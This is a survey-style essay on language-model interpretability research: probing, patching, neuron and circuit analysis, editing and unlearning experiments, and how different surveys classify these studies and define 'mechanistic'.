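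A test set that compares languages on a phenomenon they share cannot cover what is peculiar to one of them, which requires different categories. According to *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, the Chinese counterpart of BLiMP covers only nine phenomena because Mandarin has less inflection than English, and its vocabulary is based on a translation of BLiMP's. Graichen and colleagues prefer the approach of a Spanish test suite that keeps the phenomena Spanish shares with English and adds the subjunctive and flexible word order.

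The same difficulty exists within English, because minimal pairs and probes both need a property that someone has chosen and labelled beforehand. They can only test for known categories, so they could not have suggested a new one such as the separate feature for animate plural nouns in Pythia-70m.

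## Sorting studies by network component

Survey tables also record which part of the network each study examined. These entries have changed a great deal since 2019, partly because transformers replaced recurrent networks and partly because many researchers no longer expect a single neuron to represent a single property.

### From hidden states to circuits

In 2019, Belinkov and Glass listed word embeddings, the hidden states and gates of recurrent networks, sentence vectors and attention weights. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists word embeddings, the residual stream, attention heads, feed-forward blocks, neurons and autoencoder features. Barez and colleagues also describe circuits.

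| Unit | What researchers measure | What a finding can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | The fixed vector of a vocabulary entry | The property belongs to the word in any sentence |
| Recurrent state or gate | The state after each word, or how much a gate lets through | The network has carried the information this far |
| Sentence vector | One vector for the whole sentence | The information survives compression |
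| Attention weights | How much each token draws on the others | Information may flow along this route |
| Residual stream | A token's running vector after a given layer | The information is available there, whichever block wrote it |
| Attention head output | The vector a head adds to the stream | The head moves this information between tokens |
| Feed-forward neuron | One activation and the vector it scales | The neuron detects a pattern and promotes certain words |
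| Direction or subspace | The part of a vector that lies along it | Many neurons encode the property jointly |
| Autoencoder feature | A value that the autoencoder computes | The model may use a category nobody specified |
| Circuit | The joint effect of several components | These parts are enough for the task, though others may do it too |

Attention is on both lists, but the early studies covered only half of it. A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Since the matrices in each pair always act together, one can multiply them:

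$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O.$$

For given input vectors, the attention weights depend only on the product of the query and key matrices. Clark and colleagues used these weights to find a BERT head that links objects to verbs, which showed where the head attends but not what it copies. Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined the output of a head in Gemma 2B and found that it encodes grammatical number.

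The term "neuron" is ambiguous. Some authors use it for any single number in an activation vector, others only for the entries just after the non-linear function in a feed-forward block. Barez and colleagues explain that the distinction matters because the non-linear function acts on each entry separately, which gives those entries a special role in the computation. The entries of the residual stream have no such role. One could rotate all its vectors, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same model with different "neurons". A property that lines up with one entry of the residual stream may therefore do so by accident. The gates of an LSTM also act on each entry separately, so there is more reason to study single units in these older networks than single entries of the residual stream.

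Some researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the model's performance on a whole set of prompts, while others trace how features lead to the output for one prompt. A circuit traced for "The key next to the cabinets" may not be the one the model uses for a longer sentence.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it has high activations for two distinct concepts and if changing those activations affects the model's behaviour for both. A small example shows how this can mislead a researcher. Suppose that two neurons respond to four words as follows:

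| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| dogs | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| cat | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| cats | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Each neuron's activation depends on both grammatical number and which animal the word names. Neuron 1 has the same activation for "dogs" and "cat", and its correlation with number is 0.71, but the sum of the two neurons gives the number of every word. A study of single neurons would find that both encode number imperfectly, while a study of directions would find one that encodes it perfectly. If a later component reads the sum and someone ablates neuron 1, the model loses the number of "dog" and "cats" but keeps that of "dogs" and "cat", which would be hard to explain without knowing about the sum.

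Researchers usually attribute polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Barez and colleagues consider this unproven for large language models. They cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Some neurons are nevertheless easy to interpret. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Yair Lakretz and colleagues studied a network with two layers of 650 units. They switched off each unit in turn and tested subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the man". Only two units were important for carrying grammatical number over such a distance, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones. When the noun between subject and verb had the opposite number, removing the relevant unit reduced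 accuracy from roughly 90% to roughly 50%, which is chance. Another unit stayed active from the subject to its verb and helped control the two number units. Over short distances, many other units also carried number, so the network encoded it both in two specialized units and across many others.

Testing every unit is slow in a large network. In 2019, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of a probing classifier instead. A neuron to which a linear probe gives a large weight for "plural" is a candidate plural neuron. To obtain a useful ranking, they added two penalties to the probe's loss:

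$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |A_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j A_j^2,$$

where $A_j$ is the weight of neuron $j$. The first penalty favours solutions with few neurons. The second divides the weight among neurons that carry the same information. Whether a property appears concentrated or distributed therefore depends partly on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which the researcher sets. Like any probe result, the ranking doesn't show which neurons the model uses.

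Hassan Sajjad, Nadir Durrani and Fahim Dalvi surveyed this work in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2022) and sorted the methods into five groups:

- Visualisation, in which people inspect a neuron's activations on a text.
- Corpus-based methods, which collect the contexts that activate a neuron most, or search for neurons that respond to a given concept.
- Probing-based methods, such as the ranking by weights.
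- Causation-based methods, such as ablation.
- Miscellaneous methods, including the search for neurons that recur in separately trained models.

In this scheme, the unit is always a neuron and only the method varies. The scheme suits the LSTM study well, but it would have no separate row for the sum in the example above.

### Classification by causal unit

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the network as a chain of causes between input and output and calls any unit in between a mediator. It proposes classifying each study first by the type of mediator and then by how the researchers searched for it. The types include whole layers, attention and feed-forward blocks, heads, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions that do not line up with neurons.

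A mediator's importance is its indirect effect. If $m$ is some measure of the output, $v$ the mediator's normal value and $v'$ the value that the researcher substitutes, then

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid x),$$

where "do" marks an intervention. For the attention head in the earlier worked example, setting its output to zero lowered the probability of "is" from 0.40 to 0.20, and patching lowered it to 0.04. Its indirect effect is therefore 0.20 or 0.36, and Mueller and colleagues discuss the choice of $v'$ in an appendix because it can change which components seem important.

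The type of unit limits how researchers can search. Pythia-70m has 512 numbers in each residual vector, so a researcher can test them one by one. These numbers can form $2^{512}$ groups, about $10^{154}$, which is far too many to test. Directions form a continuum, and researchers have to add something to the model, such as a classifier or an autoencoder, to find one. Mueller and colleagues weigh this disadvantage against the fact that directions are easier to interpret than neurons. The added module may contribute structure of its own, as powerful probes do.

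Three studies of number agreement show what sorting by component adds. Lakretz and colleagues looked for single units and tested all of them. Lasri and colleagues looked for a subspace of BERT's vectors and found it with a series of linear classifiers. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for autoencoder features, selected by how well they separated singular from plural nouns and by their estimated effect on the verb. A table by phenomenon would put all three studies in one cell, and a table by method would probably list all three as interventional. Sorting by component shows that "two units", "a subspace" and "several features" describe different kinds of things, so they would not be competing answers even if the studies had used the same model.

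In the journal version, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) add criteria for a good mediator. It should use as little of the network as possible, explain a wide range of inputs, affect little besides the behaviour in question, and remain faithful to the original model. These aims conflict. For example, the whole network is a perfectly faithful mediator, but it is useless as an explanation. The importance of each criterion depends on the purpose. A mediator that serves as an explanation must be understandable, but one that someone only wants to edit need not be, as long as the edit works and has few side effects.

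Sorting by component is of little use for purely observational work, which includes most of the studies in Belinkov and Glass's survey. For these, the component column shows which part of the network researchers examined, but not whether that part affects the output.

### Do the layers form a pipeline?

Shi and colleagues found local information mainly in the lower of two encoder layers and global information in the upper one, and Belinkov and Glass mention similar findings for other recurrent networks. BERT-large has 24 layers, which allowed Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick to run a more detailed test in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). They asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order as traditional language software, which first tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and only later worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred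 to the same thing.

For each task, they trained a series of probes, where probe $P_l$ could use all layers up to $l$. The gain from one more layer is $\Delta_l = \mathrm{Score}(P_l) - \mathrm{Score}(P_{l-1})$, and the average position of the gains is

$$\bar{l} = \frac{\sum_l l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}.$$

The averages followed the traditional order, with part of speech first and coreference last. But in individual sentences, BERT sometimes revised a low-level decision, such as a word's part of speech, after higher-level information became available, which a strict pipeline could not do.

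The average can also fall on a layer where the probe gains nothing. If a coreference probe gained eight points at layer 2 and two points at layer 22, the average would be layer 6. Two tasks can therefore have different averages even when many of the same layers help with both. A task with many easy examples also gets a low average, even if its hard examples need the top layers.

Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined these probes in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), along with a similar study by Jawahar and colleagues, and found no conclusive support for a separation by layer. Their probe, which also took account of the token's position in the sentence, detected stronger regularities than those between layers. Position also mattered in Lasri and colleagues' results, where the layers that encoded number depended on the token. Number was easy to extract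 at every layer for nouns, but only from about halfway up for the masked verb.

According to Graichen and colleagues, the current view is that representations change gradually, in overlapping stages, from surface cues towards syntactic and hierarchical structure. Syntax can therefore peak in the middle layers without being confined to them.

This seems right for the network as a whole, but individual mechanisms can have a stricter order. A transformer can connect distant words in its first layer, so distance alone doesn't force global information into later layers. But a step that needs the result of another has to come after it. In Gemma 2B, a neuron could promote "are" only after a head in the same layer had moved information about grammatical number to the last token. Patching can establish such an order for one mechanism, which a ranking of average probe scores cannot do.

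### Does a location tell us where to intervene?

If a study finds where a model stores something, one would expect that to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with facts, using GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They took 652 facts that the model knew and located each by causal tracing, a form of patching:

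1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original feed-forward outputs at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

A layer with a large recovery presumably carries the fact. They then edited the weights of one feed-forward block at a time, with a method called ROME, to make the model give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by

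$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})},$$

the achieved share of the largest possible increase.

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

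Those two percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failed edits at that layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The additional experiments are more convincing. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing set-ups and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results and editing success were most closely related when the edit had to restore the right answer for a noisy input, which is almost the same task as tracing.

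Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. Since every block adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what another has added. They still consider tracing a reasonable way to find where a model carries information, but they treat the best place to intervene as a separate question.

Changing a model's behavior by editing a component also does not show that the behavior is localized there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reexamined a well-known result on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 heads and made the model's answers more truthful by adding a vector to those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this procedure worked much less well on random heads. But when they used training to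 find the best edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the results of retraining the output weights of all the heads.

They also tried 24 single heads, chosen at random. Editing any one of five of these heads worked as well as the full retraining, and none of the five had a high probe score. If the sample is typical, the same would be true of around 200 heads in the model, so success at one head is hardly evidence that truthfulness is located there. However, a trained edit is powerful enough that it may create a route to the behaviour that the model did not have before. That would explain why edits to random heads work so well, but it would also make a successful edit even weaker evidence about the original model.

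Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that the result depends on what one locates. In three models of seven to nine billion parameters, they edited facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had divided the recall of such facts into two steps. Feed-forward blocks first look up the sport, adding it to the vector at the athlete's name, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Locating components by their effect on the output tends to find the extraction step. Guo and colleagues instead edited the lookup step, which they located in the layers where a probe's accuracy for the sport rose sharply.

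Researchers edited a model to change the sports it associated with 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained it on the true sports of half of them and tested it on the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup step. Probes on the early layers could still read the old sport almost perfectly after the edits guided by causal tracing, which suggests that those edits had mainly kept the information from reaching the output.

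This result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changes the answer, not whether the old fact can return. The evidence is narrow. Only one task allowed a useful comparison of retraining, because in the others the facts came back too easily or not at all, whichever components the edit had changed. When the researchers edited the facts about all the athletes in one sport, most locations worked about equally well.

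All of these studies have to infer where a fact is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting information in known places. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on invented people's details, such as email addresses. The people were divided into groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied methods for removing information and checked which weights had changed. Their score is the probability that a random weight from the right set ranks above a random weight from outside it, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

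In the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515 for email addresses, although it was very good at stopping the model from giving them. A simple method that was told the right weights scored 0.915, as expected. More importantly, fewer addresses resurfaced after the simple method when the researchers retrained the model on other personal data. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best existing method prevented such resurfacing equally well. Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary training may not store memories in such confined places, in which case there would be no exact location to find.

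None of these experiments edited grammatical knowledge, and Hase and colleagues warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did change the grammatical number of Spanish verbs by altering the output of the head they had located in Gemma 2B. A further test, building on the comparison with random heads, would be to train an equally small edit at other heads and see whether it works as well.

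A correct location may still be a bad place to edit if the same weights serve other purposes. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and the three methods for removing knowledge fixed. With all three methods, models whose representations were less mixed lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep for the same amount of forgetting. In the two-neuron example, changing neuron 1 to alter number would also disturb the distinction between cats and dogs.

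## Later classifications and how they sort the same studies

Belinkov and Glass's columns for component, property and method suit a reader who wants to look up what researchers have already tested. Later surveys sort the same studies differently because they serve other purposes, such as explaining a single decision to a user, judging the strength of the evidence or finding a way to change a model. Three of the 337 articles reviewed by Graichen and colleagues show how much a study's place can vary between classifications.

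Hewitt and Manning's structural probe only reads BERT's vectors, while Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing alters them and measures the effect on word prediction. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used patching to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small for sentences like "Mary and John went to the store". *MIB* also uses sentences of this kind.

### One prediction or the whole model

In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 papers from the field's main conferences. They took the point of view of an end user who wants to know how a model arrived at a result, and divided explanations by two criteria. An explanation is local if it concerns a single input, and global if it concerns how the model predicts in general. It is self-explaining if it emerges from the prediction process itself, and post-hoc if it requires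 an additional operation afterwards. At least two reviewers read each paper and gave it one main category.

Of the 50 papers, 46 were local (35 self-explaining and 11 post-hoc) and four were global. The imbalance comes largely from how the papers were selected. Danilevsky and colleagues left out explanations that help people understand a model's behaviour in general, which rules out the structural probe, amnesic probing and probably the circuit. Their figures describe research on justifying predictions to users and don't show how many researchers study whole models.

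Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, added a middle category, the class explanation, which concerns one of a model's possible answers, such as "positive" in a film-review classifier. They also ordered methods by how abstract their explanations are and how much access to the model they require. In their view, abstract explanations are easier for people to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

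This scheme places probes among the global explanations, under "linguistic information". Madsen and colleagues introduce that category with the question of what linguistic information the model uses, but a plain probe shows only what someone can extract. The columns of their table record access to the model, not whether the researcher changes anything in it. They therefore do not separate a probe from an intervention when both require full access, although the two provide very different evidence.

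The two surveys also use "post-hoc" differently. Danilevsky and colleagues use it to mean after the prediction, while Madsen and colleagues use it to mean after training. Madsen and colleagues contrast post-hoc methods with "intrinsic" ones, which depend on a model whose design makes it interpretable. They class attribution by derivatives as post-hoc because one can apply it to any trained network. Danilevsky and colleagues list it under both headings, depending on the paper. Both surveys treat attention weights as an explanation that the model supplies, but Madsen and colleagues warn that studies have reached contradictory conclusions about whether the weights explain anything.

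Wang and colleagues' circuit explains how the model handles one type of sentence, so it fits neither "local" nor "global". *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) mentions a scope between the two, for explanations of groups of examples that have something in common. This scope seems to best fit a circuit that researchers tested on a whole set of prompts, while a circuit traced for one prompt would be local.

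Software developers still use these distinctions. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, a paper on a library of interpretability tools, distinguish global from local explanations, and methods that explain trained models from models built to be interpretable. They also separate supervised methods, for which someone names the concept beforehand, from unsupervised methods, which discover concepts in the activations. Probes are supervised, and sparse autoencoders are unsupervised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that even an autoencoder depends on human theory, because anyone who trains one assumes that features are rarely active and lie along directions. The distinction remains useful if "unsupervised" means only that nobody supplied labels.

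### Evidence, phase of training and part of the network

For a review of what models know about syntax, the strength of the evidence matters more than whether a user could follow the explanation. Graichen and colleagues adopted three classes from a 2024 review by Raphaël Millière. The first covers behavioural tests, such as minimal pairs, the second covers probing, and the third covers mechanistic studies, which investigate a model's internal dynamics.

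The classes overlap in practice. Graichen and colleagues coded a paper on internal dynamics as mechanistic even if it also contained probes or behavioural tests, which were the two most common techniques in the mechanistic papers. They found more than 80 specific methods in the mechanistic class, so readers can infer little from the label about what a team did.

The coding rule also affects apparent trends. The number of probing studies of bidirectional models such as BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues connect this drop with Belinkov's criticism of probing, which may well be part of the reason. But if a team trains a probe and then intervenes along the direction it found, the paper can count as "mechanistic" instead of "probing", so some of the decline may come from researchers who still used probes but added an intervention.

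To describe the 140 mechanistic papers in more detail, Graichen and colleagues used four dimensions from a 2024 review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves:

- **Causal nature:** whether the researchers observe, intervene or do both.
- **Phase:** whether the analysis concerns the model before, during or after training.
- **Locality:** whether it concerns large-scale representations, such as the residual stream, or small units, such as neurons.
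- **Method:** the specific technique.

Most of the 140 papers study fully trained models at the global level. "Global" here describes how much of the network is studied, whereas Danilevsky and colleagues use it for the range of inputs an explanation covers. The LSTM unit that Lakretz and colleagues found for plural subjects is local in Bereska and Gavves's sense because it is a single unit. It is closer to global in Danilevsky and colleagues' sense because it helps explain how the network carries grammatical number through many different sentences. A heatmap of the words that influenced one prediction is local with respect to the input, although its scores may depend on the entire network.

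"Intrinsic" also changes meaning. Madsen and colleagues use it for methods that depend on an interpretable design, while Graichen and colleagues use it for analysis before training. The two uses are related, since design comes before training, but a study of an ordinary network with random weights would count as intrinsic only in the second sense.

Among the three test cases, the dimension of causal nature separates the structural probe, which only observes, from amnesic probing, which intervenes, although both have "probe" or "probing" in their names. But Graichen and colleagues coded this dimension only for mechanistic papers, so if they had put amnesic probing under "probing", their database would not have recorded that it intervenes.

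### Decoding, locating and steering

The 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues separates methods for locating the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour from methods for decoding the information in its activations. Using patching to find a circuit falls in the first group, and the structural probe falls in the second. Amnesic probing belongs partly to both, because it decodes a property in order to remove it and test the effect.

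*Locate, Steer, and Improve* groups probing and circuit discovery under locating. The survey is for people who want to change models, so it moves from diagnosis to intervention to applications in alignment, capability and efficiency. Its tables tag more than 200 papers by the methods they use for locating and steering, which helps readers with a problem to fix find a precedent.

The survey defines locating as finding the causal components responsible for a behaviour. A plain probe does not do that, although it takes little compute and can help in choosing where to intervene. Ferrando and colleagues' separation is therefore better for judging evidence, while the combined category is better for planning work. Even in planning, though, the sequence of locating and then intervening can mislead, because Hase and colleagues found that the layers where patching located a fact were not generally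 the best ones to edit.

An intervention counts as locating or steering depending on its purpose. Ferrando and Costa-jussà switched Gemma 2B's Spanish verbs to the plural to test whether the model used the same mechanism as in English. A developer who wanted the model to write in the plural could perform the same operation and call it steering.

Barez and colleagues describe Rai and colleagues' 2025 survey as organised around research tasks and written for beginners. This order would presumably place a probe with work on finding features and Wang and colleagues' study with work on finding circuits. It would also help newcomers who know what they want to find out but don't know the methods. Danilevsky and colleagues' survey is the equivalent for users, because the task it covers is always explaining a result to someone who did not build the model.

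### What "mechanistic" means

Several of these surveys depend on the word "mechanistic", and researchers have never agreed on its meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that explains how a network gets from input to output by finding causal mechanisms among its intermediate representations.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights and activations.
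- **Narrow cultural:** research from the community that formed around the term, many of whose members came from AI safety.
- **Broad cultural:** all research on interpretability, especially of language models.

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about image networks. At the time, machine learning research was mostly about image classification, and interpretability research mostly produced heatmaps of the pixels that influenced a decision. Other researchers had begun to doubt these heatmaps, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished the analysis of circuits from them.

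In 2021, some of the same researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. An existing community was already using probes, studying single neurons and intervening in networks to understand these models, so the name no longer marked a difference in method. The newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums until mid-2023, and some established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing probing. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the label came to indicate who had written a paper more than what the paper did. As the new community attracted money and students, researchers from the older one adopted the label too.

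Labels based on which research community a method comes from can be hard to defend on technical grounds. In an influential 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the paper that introduced ROME, a method for editing facts. He did not count ROME itself, although it uses patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that other teams had already applied patching to neural networks in 2020. Gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah wanted to distinguish circuits from, has since become part of the mechanistic toolkit.

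The narrow technical use also has problems, as induction heads show. Given the sequence "ABABA", these attention heads find an earlier "A" and, together with other heads, attend to the token after it, so the model predicts "B". This is a causal mechanism in the narrow sense. But some researchers require an explanation to cover the complete path from input to output, and this one does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern or how it turns the attended token into a prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this requirement would exclude most early work presented as mechanistic.

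Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition of this strict kind, with four conditions. An explanation must concern the model itself, not a larger system around it, which rules out reading a chatbot's written reasoning. It must refer to things that exist in the network, not just to a convenient idealisation. It must also give a continuous chain of causes, and it must be falsifiable.

Barez and colleagues use a less demanding definition, in which mechanistic analysis must examine the model's internals and make causal claims through interventions such as ablation, patching or steering. A probe alone doesn't meet the second condition, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis when researchers use the direction it found to intervene. Barez and colleagues still cover probes in detail because descriptive methods often supply the targets for later interventions.

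They do not apply their condition consistently. A later definition in the same survey requires only that a study examine internal computations in relation to behaviour, and does not mention interventions. They also cite Clark and colleagues' plots of BERT's attention as one form of mechanistic understanding. Clark and colleagues did not intervene on the network, so their study meets the later definition but not the earlier criteria.

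### The three studies compared

Few of the surveys discuss all three test cases, so most entries in the table follow from the definitions rather than from labels the authors assigned.

| Scheme | Structural probe | Amnesic probing | Patched circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues: what an explanation covers | Outside the survey | Outside the survey | Probably outside the survey |
| Madsen and colleagues: what an explanation covers | Global | Global | No exact place, as it covers one type of input |
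| Millière's classes, as Graichen and colleagues apply them | Probing | Mechanistic | Mechanistic |
| Bereska and Gavves: causal nature, phase, locality | Observational, after training, global | Interventional, after training, global | Interventional, after training, local |
| Ferrando and colleagues: locating or decoding | Decoding | Decoding, then a test of behaviour | Locating |
| *Locate, Steer, and Improve* | Locating | Between locating and steering | Locating |
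| Barez and colleagues: internals and intervention | Not mechanistic | Mechanistic | Mechanistic |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe: narrow technical use | Not mechanistic | Mechanistic | Mechanistic |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe: narrow cultural use | Not mechanistic | Not mechanistic | Mechanistic |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi: four conditions | Not mechanistic | Not mechanistic | Mechanistic if the account has no gaps |

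Everyone would describe the structural probe experiment the same way, and it would count as mechanistic only under broad uses of the word. The only substantive disagreement is over whether finding a property in a layer counts as locating anything, which depends on whether "locating" means finding information or finding the causes of a behaviour.

Amnesic probing is the hardest to place. Barez and colleagues count it as mechanistic because it changes the model's internals and measures the effect, although they discuss it with other probes in their chapter on intermediate representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions exclude it because it does not explain step by step how BERT uses part of speech, even though it gives causal evidence that BERT predicts words less well without that information. It is also not mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense, but only because Elazar and colleagues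 belonged to the older community.

The circuit is mechanistic by almost any definition, but it is an open question how much of the model's behaviour it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. A circuit that reproduces the right answers meets the weaker standard, but researchers need further tests to show that it meets the stronger one.

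The three methods are less like rivals than the table suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier work by Harding, give three tests for whether an activation pattern $h(x)$ represents a property $z$:

1. **Information:** the mutual information $I(h(x); z)$ is high enough for someone to train a successful probe.
2. **Use:** removing the information makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it.
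3. **Misrepresentation:** inserting the information from another input makes the model treat $x$ as if it had the property.

Three tests can examine how a model handles grammatical number in "The author near the senators". A probe can test whether the vector at "author" carries the information that the noun is singular. A removal experiment can erase that information and test whether the model then has trouble choosing between "is" and "are". Patching in the activation from "The authors near the senators" can test whether the model then wrongly chooses "are". The first test combines what is encoded with what is extractable, and the second concerns what is used. The third is stricter than the second, because general damage to the model would rarely be enough to pass it.

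A classification that puts each study in only one class can hide this relation. If researchers run all three tests on the same property, a single label will leave out at least one of them.

### What a count of mechanistic papers means

The choice of definition matters most in counts of papers. Graichen and colleagues classify 140 of their 337 articles (42%) as mechanistic. They include purely observational work on internal dynamics, so they can count an analysis of what BERT's heads attend to, which Barez and colleagues' criteria would exclude.

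Only about 64 or 27 papers would remain under those criteria, depending on which total Graichen and colleagues' 19% for interventional methods refers to. The change in criteria alone would reduce the mechanistic share of the literature from 42% to about 19% or 8%.

The change also affects the conclusions. Graichen and colleagues found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge in 79% of the mechanistic papers, or about 111. Even if these included every interventional paper, at least 47 would be purely observational assuming there were 64 interventional papers, and at least 84 assuming there were 27. The 79% figure means that most papers that looked inside a model reported signs of syntax there, but a reader who knows only Barez and colleagues' definition could easily take all 111 as evidence that models rely on syntax.

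Graichen and colleagues are open about this, and they complain that too few studies intervene. Under the stricter definition, the same complaint would be that too few studies are mechanistic. The finding that most mechanistic papers are observational is informative under the broad definition but contradicts the strict one, which counts only studies that intervene.

Both definitions suit their purposes. A review of the literature on syntax should be able to include early studies that were written without a later definition in mind, and the broad rule also spares the reviewers from judging whether each causal claim is justified. Barez and colleagues want to know whether understanding models makes the models safer, and for that purpose mistaking a correlation for a mechanism is a serious risk. They add that a successful intervention is much weaker evidence than a precise account of the mechanism,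 so a study that is "mechanistic" in their sense may still have a weak result.

It seems best to avoid the word when counting studies, and instead report how many examine internals and how many of those intervene on them. Readers from either community would understand both numbers the same way.

### Why one scheme is not enough

These schemes record different facts, so they are difficult to merge into a single standard, though doing so would make surveys easier to compare. Whether an explanation covers one input or many is independent of whether the researchers intervened, and neither depends on whether anyone wants to use the result to improve a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what a person wants to do with it, for example whether they need a guarantee about the model's performance or only a way to steer it. The best classification also depends on what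 a person wants to use it for.

The distinction between local and global explanations is most useful to someone who has to justify rejecting a loan application. A linguist comparing evidence about grammatical agreement needs to know whether it comes from outputs, probes or interventions. An engineer can start from the tables of locating and steering methods, and someone assessing a claim about safety should start from Barez and colleagues' distinction between description and intervention. The cultural uses of "mechanistic" help only in explaining the field's history, such as why two groups published similar methods without citing each other.

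Coding each paper under several schemes takes more work, and readers have to remember that "local" may refer to an input or to a neuron. Authors can reduce the confusion by writing "explains one input" or "concerns a single neuron." Graichen and colleagues' database already lets readers sort the same articles in different ways. It would be sensible to extend it to record whether the researchers intervened in each study, including the probing studies. A search for interventions would then find amnesic probing, whichever class it belonged to.

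## What the classifications leave out

A row in Belinkov and Glass's main table shows that someone trained a classifier to find, for example, tense in the states of a translation system. It does not show how well the classifier did, how well it would have done on uninformative vectors, or whether the system's translations were in the right tense. Belinkov and Glass raise the last problem in their text, citing two studies of translation systems in which scores for the systems' internal states did not match their output. Both results are more ambiguous than the survey's short description suggests.

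### Two studies of translation systems

"He made dinner" becomes "Hizo la comida" in Spanish if he finished making it and "Hacía la comida" if he was in the middle of it. French has a similar pair of past tenses, the passé composé and the imparfait. English "made" does not mark this difference, which linguists call aspect, so a translation system has to infer it from the verb's meaning and the rest of the sentence.

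In *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*, Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017) trained networks to translate film subtitles from English into French and Spanish. They labelled each English sentence by which past tense the reference translation used, and trained a logistic regression to predict this label from the encoder's sentence vector. Then they checked which tense the network used in its own translations. One set of 2,000 test sentences contained all kinds of verbs, while the hardest set contained only verbs that take either tense about equally often.

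| Test set | Always the commoner tense (%) | Probe (%) | Translations scored as correct (%) | Correct among translations with one of the two tenses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, all verbs | 64.6 | 91.0 | 79.1 | 91.7 |
| French, hardest verbs | 72.6 | 77.1 | 67.2 | 79.8 |
| Spanish, all verbs | 76.7 | 87.1 | 57.7 | 87.3 |
| Spanish, hardest verbs | 60.7 | 66.1 | 49.2 | 65.5 |

Vanmassenhove and colleagues conclude from the gap between the probe's results and the translations that the network loses some of the information while generating the translation. Belinkov and Glass cite this as evidence that a network may not use the information a probe finds.

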